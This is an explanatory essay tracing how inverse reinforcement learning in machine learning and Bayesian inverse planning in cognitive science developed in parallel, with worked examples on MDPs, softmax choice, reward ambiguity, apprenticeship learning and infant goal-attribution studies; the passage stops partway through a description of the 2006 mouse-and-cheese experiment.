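# The parallel development of Bayesian inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

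## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse planning are nearly the same calculation. Both start from a record of what an agent did, assume that it acted more or less sensibly in pursuit of some objective, and infer that objective. Machine learning researchers took up the problem in 1998, looking for a way to recover an expert's objectives and pass them on to machines. A group of cognitive scientists at MIT reached it in the mid-2000s because they wanted to explain how people infer one another's goals. The two groups had little contact, and the machine learning researchers neglected the other group's work more. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2006), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, name inverse reinforcement learning as perhaps the closest existing method to human reasoning about intentions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in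 *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use almost the same equations but cite no psychology.

Both labels are still in use. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from a few examples, says that inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function that makes the behaviour approximately optimal, whereas Bayesian inverse planning treats the behaviour as the output of a roughly rational planner and inverts the planner. A newcomer could easily take these for different methods. Seeing how much they share requires a few definitions, which are common to both literatures.

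### From wants to behaviour

Researchers in both fields describe the agent with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice that Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard developed in the years up to 1960. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, and rewards or costs. For example, a person might be on a straight street with seven corners, two blocks from a bakery at the western end and four blocks from a grocer's at the eastern end. The states are the seven corners, and the actions are to walk a block east, walk a block west, or stay put. The transition probabilities give the chance of ending up at each corner after each action. They are all 0 or 1 on dry pavement but might not be on icy pavement. The reward function assigns numbers to states or actions according to how good they are for the agent. If the person wants groceries, every block walked and every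 pause costs 1 until they reach the grocer's.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set costs in this way for the agents in their maze experiments, with a somewhat higher cost for diagonal steps. They define a goal as a state or sequence of states that the agent tries to reach. As the street example shows, a goal is a special kind of reward function, one that assigns a small cost to everything the agent does before reaching it. The same scheme applies to much more than walking. In their golf example, the state includes the ball's position and the current score, an action is a choice of club and shot, the transition probabilities reflect how uncertain a difficult shot is, and each shot costs 1.

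A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, define a rational agent as one that follows an optimal policy, meaning the policy with the highest expected total reward. To find it the agent must look past the next step, and the Q-value does this. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s. If the agent acts optimally from then on, the Q-values satisfy a recursive equation that Bellman introduced:

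Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the street example, γ can be 1 because the trip ends. Each action, including staying put, has a reward of −1, so the best total reward the person can get is −1 from one block away from the grocer's, −2 from two blocks away, and −4 from the starting corner, four blocks away. From that corner, a step east leaves three blocks to go, so its Q-value is −4. Staying put leaves four blocks, which gives −5, and a step west leaves five, which gives −6.

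The forward problem is to compute behaviour from the reward function and the rest of the Markov decision process. Planning algorithms solve it when the transition probabilities are available, and reinforcement learning algorithms solve it by trial and error when they are not.

### The inverse problem

Suppose the reward function is unknown, but everything else is known and there is a record of the person's steps. The problem is then to infer what the person wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed this problem in 1998, and Ramachandran and Amir adopt his definition. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this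 as reinforcement learning with the input and output swapped.

The question predates both fields' interest in it. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching an optimal controller, and economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

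Researchers in both fields infer the reward function rather than copy the person's steps because it remains useful when circumstances change. If workmen close the pavement between the third and fourth corners, a record of the person's habits at each corner becomes nearly useless, but an observer who has worked out that the person wants groceries can predict the detour. Ramachandran and Amir call the reward function the most succinct, robust and transferable representation of a task. The MIT group objected in 2006 to earlier models of goal recognition that stored policies, because a stored policy fails once the environment changes in an unexpected way.

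### The softmax choice rule

An observer who assumes that an agent is perfectly rational can wrongly rule out the agent's actual goal. As Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an optimal policy normally picks a single action in each state. If the person on the street takes one step west before turning round and walking to the grocer's, the perfectly rational model gives that walk a probability of zero, and the observer has to rule out the grocer's as the goal even though the person went there.

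So both literatures soften the assumption. Under the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its Q-value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": compute the exponential for every available action, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. (Ramachandran and Amir write α for it, and Rawat and Rust use β for the discount factor, which can confuse anyone who reads across the literatures.) For the person who wants groceries, with Q-values of −4, −5 and −6, the rule gives these probabilities for the next action:

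| β | East | Stay | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

When β is 0, the person moves at random, regardless of what they want. As β grows, they become more likely to choose the best action, and in the limit they always choose it, as a perfectly rational agent would. The formula depends only on the product of β and Q, so a β of 5 can't be interpreted without knowing the units of reward. For example, multiplying every cost by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the table unchanged.

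Researchers interpret the randomness in an agent's choices differently. Baker and colleagues use it to account for planning lapses and unexplained deviations from the direct path. Ramachandran and Amir describe their parameter as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices, a tradition that Rawat and Rust compare with inverse reinforcement learning, assume that the agent makes no mistakes but responds to things the observer cannot see, such as a friend waving from the western corner. With a suitable assumption about the distribution of these unseen influences, they arrive at the same formula. Cao and colleagues derive it from an agent that receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

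These versions use the same form of rule with slightly different Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir use the Q-value of an agent who acts optimally after the present step. Baker and colleagues (2006) compute it for an agent who keeps choosing by the same noisy rule, and Cao and colleagues add the bonus for variety. The differences shrink as β grows, since an agent who rarely errs loses little to future errors. They can matter at low β, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat Boltzmann-rational agents and bonus-seeking agents as separate cases.

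### Bayes' rule for goals

The softmax rule runs forward, from a goal to the probability of each action. Bayes' rule turns it round. In the form that Baker and colleagues gave it in 2009:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any behaviour. The middle term is the likelihood, the product of the probabilities that the choice rule gives to each step. The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir's rule has the same form, but their hypotheses are reward functions that assign a number to every state, while Baker and colleagues consider a much more restricted set of goals.

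Suppose the observer begins with no idea which shop the person on the street is heading for. A step east is probable if the person wants the grocer's and improbable if they want the bakery, so it shifts the posterior towards the grocer's. A pause leaves the posterior unchanged because it is one unit worse than the best action under either goal, and so equally likely under both. If both shops lay to the east, eastward steps would also leave the posterior unchanged, and the observer would learn which shop the person wanted only when the person reached the nearer one and either went in or walked on.

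The rationality parameter also governs how much an observer can learn. If β is 0, every action has the same probability under every goal, so the posterior equals the prior however long the observer watches. If β is large, a single step may be nearly enough to identify the goal, but a wandering path becomes very unlikely under any goal. Baker and colleagues note in their 2009 paper that a high β fits shortest paths very well and noisy ones very poorly, while a low β fits most paths moderately and none closely. They chose the value that best matched people's judgments, which was 2 in one experiment and 5 in another with less noisy paths.

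### Reward ambiguity

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour does not determine its reward function. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, then walking east, walking west and standing still all have a Q-value of zero, so every policy is optimal and the zero reward is consistent with anything the agent does. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) call the general problem degeneracy, meaning that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

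The softmax rule disposes of the zero reward, or at least makes it expensive. With all Q-values equal the rule predicts aimless wandering, and four eastward steps in a row would have one chance in 81. It does not dispose of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, one can pick any function v that assigns a number to each state and construct a reward function that produces exactly this policy. In the notation used here, and for their bonus-seeking version of the softmax agent, the reward is

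R(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Counting the unknowns shows why. If the same three actions are available at all seven corners, the reward function has 21 numbers. The policy supplies only 14, two independent probabilities per corner, since the third follows from the other two. That leaves seven numbers free, one for each corner. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the person wants something at the end of the street or gets a little satisfaction from each block walked eastward, because different mixtures of immediate and later rewards can produce the same steps.

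More varied evidence can narrow this down. Cao and colleagues show that if the observer sees an agent act on the same reward function under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, the reward is determined up to an added constant. For example, if the grocer's moves, somebody who was walking east to reach it will change direction, but somebody who enjoys walking east will not. Without such variation, the observer must make a further assumption. Ng and Russell suggest heuristics that favour the reward function that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir express the assumption as a prior over reward functions. Baker and colleagues restrict the hypotheses to the kinds of goal that people find natural, such as reaching an object, perhaps via another place.

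How much the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate observe that a wrong reward function is good enough for imitating an expert if it yields the right behaviour, but not for learning what a person prefers. The cognitive scientists had a third purpose, which was to find out which of the many possible explanations human observers settle on. Their "agents" were shapes on a screen with no true reward function to recover, so they scored a model by its agreement with people's ratings. Ramachandran and Amir instead scored theirs by the distance between the reward function it inferred and the one that had generated the behaviour.

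### The main papers by date

- **1998:** Russell poses the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in a short conference abstract.
- **2000:** Ng and Russell characterise the reward functions that fit a given policy and offer three algorithms for choosing among them.
- **2004:** Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the method to learn a task from an expert's demonstrations.
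- **2006:** Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe model the understanding of other people's actions as Bayesian inverse planning.
- **2007:** Ramachandran and Amir publish Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and Baker and colleagues compare several inverse planning models with human judgments.
- **2009:** Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum bring the psychological work together in three experiments.
- **2015 to 2016:** Owain Evans and colleagues infer the preferences of agents with human biases, among them a tendency to overweight the near future.

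## Inverse reinforcement learning from 1998 to 2004

### Russell's question

Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for that July's Conference on Computational Learning Theory. Most of the works he cites are about machines that learn and act under uncertainty. His observer has the three sources of evidence described earlier: the agent's behaviour, its sensory input and a model of the environment. The sensory input matters because an agent can respond only to what it perceives. Someone who walks to a grocer's that closed an hour ago may want groceries and not know that it has closed. The observer needs the model of the environment to know what else the agent could have done, since a detour is evidence of a person's wishes only if a shorter way was open.

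Russell's reasons had as much to do with biology as with engineering. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, humans and animals have no directly visible reward functions, so their goals have to be inferred from their behaviour. Six of the 23 works in Russell's reference list deal with animal behaviour or learning, including a 1995 model by Montague and colleagues of how bees learn which flowers to visit and a 1995 model by Doya and Sejnowski of how young birds learn their song. Both are reinforcement learning models, and in both the modellers had to supply the reward.

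That is a weak point in such models, and Ng and Russell discussed it two years later with the bee as their example. A bee may care about flight distance, time, wind and predators as well as nectar, so a modeller who assumes that its reward is just the nectar it collects may be wrong. Nobody can say in advance how much weight the bee gives to each, so modellers have to infer the weights from where it flies.

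Two other works on the list concern the gaits of horses. In 1981 Hoyt and Taylor reported that horses choose their gait and speed in a way that keeps the energy cost low. In 1991 Farley and Taylor argued that the change from trot to gallop has a mechanical trigger, the force on the horse's legs. Biologists therefore already had two rival accounts of what a horse tries to minimize, both based on evidence from the horse's own behaviour. Their question is a case of the general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which here is to find a reward function that would make the horse's choices of gait optimal.

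### The economists' earlier version

Russell's list also includes two economists, Thomas Sargent and John Rust. Sargent's 1978 paper estimates firms' demand for labour on the assumption that they plan ahead. If hiring and firing quickly is costly, a firm that expects wages to rise will adjust its workforce gradually, so changes in employment over time carry information about those hidden costs.

In his best-known application, published in 1987, Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine or keep it running. Replacement was expensive, but an old engine cost more to maintain and might break down. Rust treated this as a Markov decision process, with mileage as the state, and asked which costs would best explain the replacements Zurcher had made.

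His method has two loops. The outer loop tries values for the unknown costs, and the inner loop solves the decision process for those costs to find the probability of every decision in the record. The outer loop then adjusts the costs until the whole record is as probable as possible. Decisions have probabilities because the method assumes, as described in the previous section, that the decision maker responds to things the economist cannot see. Rawat and Rust call this family of methods dynamic discrete choice and trace it back to McFadden's 1973 work on one-off choices. Almost any reward-learning algorithm that solves the planning problem again for each candidate reward has the same two loops.

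Economists wanted the costs to predict what people would do under untried policies. Denmark, for instance, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and has changed it too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose study Rawat and Rust describe, estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and computed how the same drivers would behave under different taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

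Economists also ran into reward ambiguity. They usually deal with it by assuming that the reward for one action in every state is known, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when circumstances change. Rust (1992) raises a more basic doubt, whether people act optimally, in the title of the working paper *Do People Behave According to Bellman's Principle of Optimality*. Russell cites a later version of this paper.

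Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that dynamic discrete choice and the later maximum entropy form of inverse reinforcement learning are the same model. When their scales match, a given reward function produces the same Q-values, policy and distribution of observed behaviour in both, so no amount of this behavioural data could distinguish an agent with hidden influences on its choices from one that likes to vary them.

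### Which rewards fit a policy

In 2000, Ng and Russell made a stricter assumption than the economists had. Their agent behaves optimally, without noise or hidden influences, and in the first case they consider, the observer knows its entire policy. But they put no limit on the form of the reward function, which can assign any number to any state. They then set out to find every reward function under which the policy is optimal.

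The derivation is short, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of robotics lecture slides, goes through it line by line. Relabel the actions in each state so that the one the policy picks is always a₁. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under a₁, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state, and Pₐ for the same table under some other action a. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, and V the list of values, meaning the total discounted reward that the agent collects from each state if it follows the policy. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

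V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to a better next state. The reward of the current state plays no part in that comparison, because the agent receives it whatever it does. So the requirement is that P₁V be at least as large as PₐV in every state. Substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

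(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The second bracket turns rewards into long-run values, and the first compares where two actions lead. R is only multiplied by known numbers, so each line is a linear inequality, and an observer can solve the whole set by computer.

On the street with seven corners, suppose the person walks east from every corner and stays at the grocer's on the seventh. This is optimal if the value of being at a corner never falls from one corner to the next as they go east. Equivalently, the reward at each corner must be no higher than a weighted average of the rewards they collect afterwards, with sooner rewards weighted more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.9, let each moment at the grocer's have a reward of 1, and let the only other reward come from a busker on the fourth corner. Walking past the busker is then optimal as long as the music is worth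 at most 0.81 per moment to the person. An observer who sees them walk past learns only this upper limit, and can't tell whether the music is worth 0.8 to them, or zero, or whether they hate it.

### Choosing one of them

Since the zero reward always satisfies the condition, the inequalities alone do not give a usable answer. Ng and Russell therefore add a preference among the rewards that pass. They look for the one that makes the policy's action beat the next best action by as much as possible, added up over all states, and they subtract a penalty for large rewards:

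maximise Σ [Q(s, a₁) − max Q(s, a)] − λ Σ |R(s)|

Both sums run over the states, and the maximum is over the actions other than a₁. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A cap on the size of each reward keeps the answer finite, since otherwise doubling every reward would double the margin. The problem can be written as a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, teaches a variant that adds up the margins over every other action instead of using only the margin over the next best.

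The penalty has a large effect on the answer. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards capped at 1 in either direction, the programme gives these rewards for the person who always walks east:

| λ | Corners 1 to 6 | Corner 7 (the grocer's) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 each | 1 |
| 2 | 0 each | 1 |
| 5 | 0 each | 0 |

Without a penalty, the person hates every corner except the last. With a moderate penalty, they want to be at the grocer's and are indifferent to everything else, which most people would find the natural reading. With a heavy penalty, the reward is zero again. The behaviour is identical in all three rows, so the observer cannot use it to choose λ. That choice reflects a belief that agents tend to want few things, which may well be a good belief but does not come from the data.

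This first algorithm needs a list of all the states. The second handles state spaces too large to list, such as the possible positions and speeds of a car. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of known functions of the state and looks for the weights. This produces infinitely many inequalities, so the programme checks a sample of them. The weighted sum may only approximate the true reward, in which case there might be no weights that satisfy every inequality, so Ng and Russell let the programme violate them with a penalty.

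The third algorithm, the most relevant of the three to later work, is for an observer who has a finite set of recorded trajectories but not the expert's policy. It estimates the expert's performance under a candidate reward by averaging over the trajectories, and compares this with the performance of a collection of other policies. It picks the reward that most favours the expert over those policies, computes the optimal policy for that reward, adds that policy to the collection and repeats. Parr judges the algorithm neither very practical nor efficient, "but still important first step".

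Ng and Russell tested their methods on three small problems. In the first, an agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid from the lower-left square to the upper-right one, and on 30 per cent of its moves it goes in a random direction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, an informal reimplementation by Shaz-5, obtained a reward function close to the true one on this grid. The second problem was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The third used a continuous version of the grid and gave the algorithm only sampled trajectories. Ng and Russell could check each result because they had written the true reward themselves, whereas nobody knows the true reward of a bee.

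### From explaining to reproducing

Rawat and Rust quote the two motives that Ng and Russell gave in 2000. One was to use reinforcement learning as a model of how animals and humans learn, and the other was to build "an intelligent agent that can behave successfully in a particular domain". By 2004 the second had become the main one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, starts with the difficulty of programming a car to drive. Drivers trade off safe distances, speed, lane choice, pedestrians and much else, and Abbeel and Ng doubt that they could write down the right weights even though they can both drive. The paper drops the earlier example of bees and mentions biology only in a footnote, on work showing that simple reward functions, such as keeping arm movements smooth, can explain complicated behaviour.

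Abbeel and Ng use the term "apprenticeship learning" for learning a task from an expert's demonstrations. Most earlier methods copied the expert directly, by training a program to map each state to the action the expert took there. This fails in motorway driving because the traffic is different every time, so Abbeel and Ng set out to learn the reward function instead.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each a number between 0 and 1 that describes something about the state:

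R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

For a driver, one feature might be 1 whenever the car is in the right-hand lane and another 1 whenever it is hitting something. The weights w are unknown. Because the reward is linear, the expected total reward of a policy π depends on only k numbers, which Abbeel and Ng call its feature expectations:

μ(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗφ(sₜ), and so value of π = w · μ(π)

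Each feature expectation is a discounted total of how much of that feature the policy runs into. The observer can estimate the expert's totals by averaging over demonstrations, without knowing anything about w. (The econometricians Hotz and Miller had computed essentially the same discounted totals in 1993 to avoid solving the decision problem again for every guess at the reward, as Rawat and Rust's account of their method shows.)

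The paper's central step is to show that the learner can match the expert's performance without identifying the reward function. Abbeel and Ng assume that the weights are not too large. If the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies' total rewards then differ by at most ε, whatever the weights are.

To find such a policy, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

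1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, and it closely resembles the third algorithm in Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. It finds the direction that best separates the expert's point from all the others, the same problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two classes of data. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that replaces this optimisation with a projection onto a line.

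The street is an example of the case mentioned earlier, in which a wrong reward function is good enough for imitation but not for learning preferences. Let the features be "at the bakery" and "at the grocer's", with a discount factor of 0.9. The expert starts on the third corner, walks four blocks east to the grocer's and stays there, which gives feature expectations of 0 and 6.56. Suppose the algorithm's first policy goes to the bakery instead and stays there, which gives 8.1 and 0. The best separating weights are then about −0.78 for the bakery and 0.63 for the grocer's. The optimal policy for those weights walks to the grocer's and matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops. Its last reward function describes someone who dislikes the bakery more than they like the grocer's, but the real person may be fond of the bakery. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily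 recover the underlying reward.

### The guarantee and its limits

Abbeel and Ng prove two results. The algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to k, the number of features. And with a tolerance ε, it performs within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Neither bound depends on the number of states, so a task with a very large state space can still need few demonstrations if a short list of features captures the reward. If the features miss part of the reward, the loss in performance grows only in proportion to the part they miss. The expert does not have to be optimal, because the guarantee is relative to the expert's own performance.

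The guarantee concerns average reward, so an agent can satisfy it while behaving very differently from the expert. The algorithm returns a collection of policies, and it may be that none of them matches the expert on its own. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer either inspect the policies and choose an acceptable one, or have the agent pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities set so that its average performance matches the expert's. Under the second option, an agent that drives perfectly on nine days and recklessly on the tenth could match a consistently mediocre driver.

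According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2010. They argued that margin methods require the demonstration to be clearly better than every alternative, whereas real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something the expert cared about. This objection helped motivate the move to probabilistic methods.

The first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward, and 30 per cent of moves failed and went in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region. The copying methods needed far more demonstrations, and the two regional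 ones never reached the expert's level with any number of demonstrations, because one rule per region is too crude. The reward-based algorithm came close to the expert after only a few trajectories, and needed even fewer when it was given the regions that carried a reward.

The theoretical bound is much more pessimistic than these results. For this grid, with a discount factor of 0.99, it gives a figure of about 100,000 demonstrations to come within a tenth of the largest possible total reward with 95 per cent probability. The bound does not depend on the size of the grid, but it is a poor guide to how many demonstrations to collect.

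### The driving simulator

The second experiment tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane motorway. The car moved at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any lane or off the road on either side. Since it could not brake, leaving the road was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Of the 15 features, five described the car's position across the road and ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each demonstration. Abbeel and Ng then chose a policy by inspection.

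The table shows the discounted share of time that the expert and the learned policy each spent in collisions, and the weight on collisions in the recovered reward.

| Style | Expert | Learned | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
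| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The weights have the expected signs. The last row is the most informative because the expert there crashed as often as in the fourth style, but without trying to. The algorithm put almost no weight on collisions and a weight of 0.81 on being in the middle lane, so in this case it separated the driver's goal from an incidental result. Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, though their theory gives no guarantees about them.

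The match was looser elsewhere. The nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, but the learned policy spent only 32 per cent there. The demonstrators had never written down a reward function for any of the styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not score the result against a true reward. They relied on the feature expectations and on their own judgment that each video showed the right style.

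Researchers soon applied the approach to physical robots. Lecture slides on *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describe a four-legged robot that Kolter, Abbeel and Ng trained in 2008 with a reward function of 25 features. They demonstrated footsteps and a body path on one fairly simple board, used the algorithm to learn the feature weights, and tested the robot on terrain it had never crossed.

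## Inverse planning in cognitive science from 2006 to 2009

Abbeel and Ng wanted a car that drove well, whereas the cognitive scientists at MIT wanted to know how people make sense of behaviour they are only watching. Baker and colleagues open their 2006, 2007 and 2009 papers with a woman who is walking down the street when she stops, turns round and runs the other way. An onlooker can quickly find several sensible explanations. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, may have just finished an errand such as posting a letter, or may simply be behaving erratically. By 2007, Baker and colleagues had turned each of these explanations into a mathematical model. They took the models' central assumption from a philosopher and much of the motivating evidence from experiments on infants.

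### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, the observer reasons from the thing's physical make-up, as a cook does about a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will do what it was built to do, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett thinks that people take this stance towards one another all the time, mostly without noticing, and that it also works on clams, chess computers and thermostats.

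Dennett's main rule for assigning beliefs is to credit the agent with every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience, so a false belief needs a special explanation. The MIT models adopt the simplest version, in which the agent knows the whole layout of its surroundings. Dennett advises starting from ideal rationality and revising downward as circumstances dictate, but he sets aside the question of how to interpret agents who reason badly. The rationality parameter is one way to quantify this revision. Dennett's strategy predicts actions from beliefs and desires, while Baker and colleagues use the same principle to work backward from actions.

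### Infants and the jumping circle

In the early 1990s, psychologists in Budapest asked whether infants take the intentional stance. Some researchers already thought so, because infants under one can tell agents from other objects and use gestures to get what they want. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues replied that both abilities have simpler explanations. They proposed a stricter test: whether an infant expects an agent to find a new and sensible way to its goal when the situation changes.

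They used the habituation method, in which experimenters show an infant the same scene until the infant loses interest, then show new scenes and time how long the infant looks at each. A longer look suggests that the scene was less expected. In the repeated scene, a small circle jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two new scenes. In one, the small circle jumped as before, and in the other, it went straight to the large circle.

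Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports that 9- and 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump, although it was the familiar movement. Infants who had merely got used to a movement should have looked longer at the straight line, which was more novel. In a control version, the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump had never served a purpose, and these infants did not look longer at it. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) credit this line of work with first demonstrating that infants expect agents to act efficiently.

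Two of the Budapest researchers soon narrowed their claim. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that an infant can form the expectation without attributing any beliefs or desires. The infant only has to relate an action, an end state and the physical constraints by applying what they call the principle of rational action. Under this principle, the end state explains the action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach it under those constraints. They compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" cites a future state of the world, while "it wanted to be on the other side" cites a state of the chicken's mind. On their account, infants begin with the first kind of explanation and later need the second to understand somebody who is pretending or mistaken.

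Because the principle relates three things, an infant should be able to infer any one of them from the other two. Csibra describes a test in which 12-month-olds watched a large ball follow a small one. The small ball passed through a narrow gap in a barrier, and the large one went round the barrier and continued in the same direction until both had left the screen. The infants never saw it catch the small ball. When the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour, as though they had inferred that it was chasing the small one.

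Some critics accepted these data but not the appeal to rationality. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, argue that the infants attributed a goal to the small circle and nothing more. Anything that pursues a goal has to adjust its movements when circumstances change, which they regard as motor competence. They point out that if infants credited only rational agents with goals, an irrational agent with a goal would be a contradiction. They ask what an infant would make of a ball that jumps higher than it needs to, or turns two somersaults on the way over.

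The softmax choice rule gives a natural answer to that question. A pointless somersault makes the goal of reaching the other ball less likely, but the observer will still infer that goal if no other explains the path better. Baker and colleagues made the related criticism in 2006 that the original account of the infant studies treated goal inference almost as a logical deduction. They thought the evidence in real situations was too uncertain for that.

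### Simple goals and via-points

The Baker and colleagues paper of 2006, presented at the NIPS machine learning conference, applies the Markov decision process to an agent on a grid of squares. The agent can step to any of the eight neighbouring squares unless a wall is in the way, or stay where it is. Both the agent and the observer know where the walls are. The model then works as follows:

1. List the possible goals. A simple goal is to end up on a particular square. A complex goal is to end up there after passing through another particular square, the via-point.
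2. Give each goal a prior probability, with simple goals favoured by a fixed factor.
3. For each goal, compute the expected cost of reaching it from every square. The method is value iteration, which keeps updating each square's cost from the costs of its neighbours until the numbers settle.
4. Apply the softmax choice rule and Bayes' rule to the observed steps, as in the earlier street example. If the observer has seen several journeys, multiply the probabilities across all of them.

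The model can also predict a journey that the observer has not yet seen. It does this by averaging over the goals, weighting each one by its posterior probability:

P(new path | old paths) = Σ P(new path | goal) × P(goal | old paths)

The environment can differ between the old paths and the new one. The experimenters in Budapest tested infants on such a change when they removed the rectangle.

The street with seven corners can show how the prior and the evidence interact. Suppose there is a post box on the second corner. A person may want only to reach the grocer's on the seventh corner (the simple goal) or to go there by way of the post box (the complex goal), and an observer starts out thinking the simple goal 50 times as likely. The person sets out from the third corner, walks one block west to the post box, and then walks east to the grocer's. With β at 1, the westward step has a probability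 of 9.0 per cent under the simple goal and 66.5 per cent under the complex one, so it is about 7.4 times as probable under the complex goal. Every later step is equally probable under both.

One such trip reduces the odds from 50 to 1 to about 7 to 1. A second makes them roughly even, and after a third the post box is the better explanation by about 8 to 1. A single trip to the post box from the fifth corner would be as strong evidence as all three, because it includes three steps in the wrong direction. A trip from the first corner would be no evidence, since the post box is on the way.

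### The mouse and the cheese

The experiment in the 2006 paper has the same structure. Sixteen adults watched animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese in a box with one internal wall. The experimenters told them that the mouse had learned to take a more or less direct path to the cheese from wherever it started. In one condition, all four of the mouse's journeys fit this description. In the other, the mouse ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box before going to the cheese. All the journeys in both conditions passed through that spot, so the mouse could always have had the complex goal of visiting the spot and then the cheese, but in the first condition the spot was on the way.

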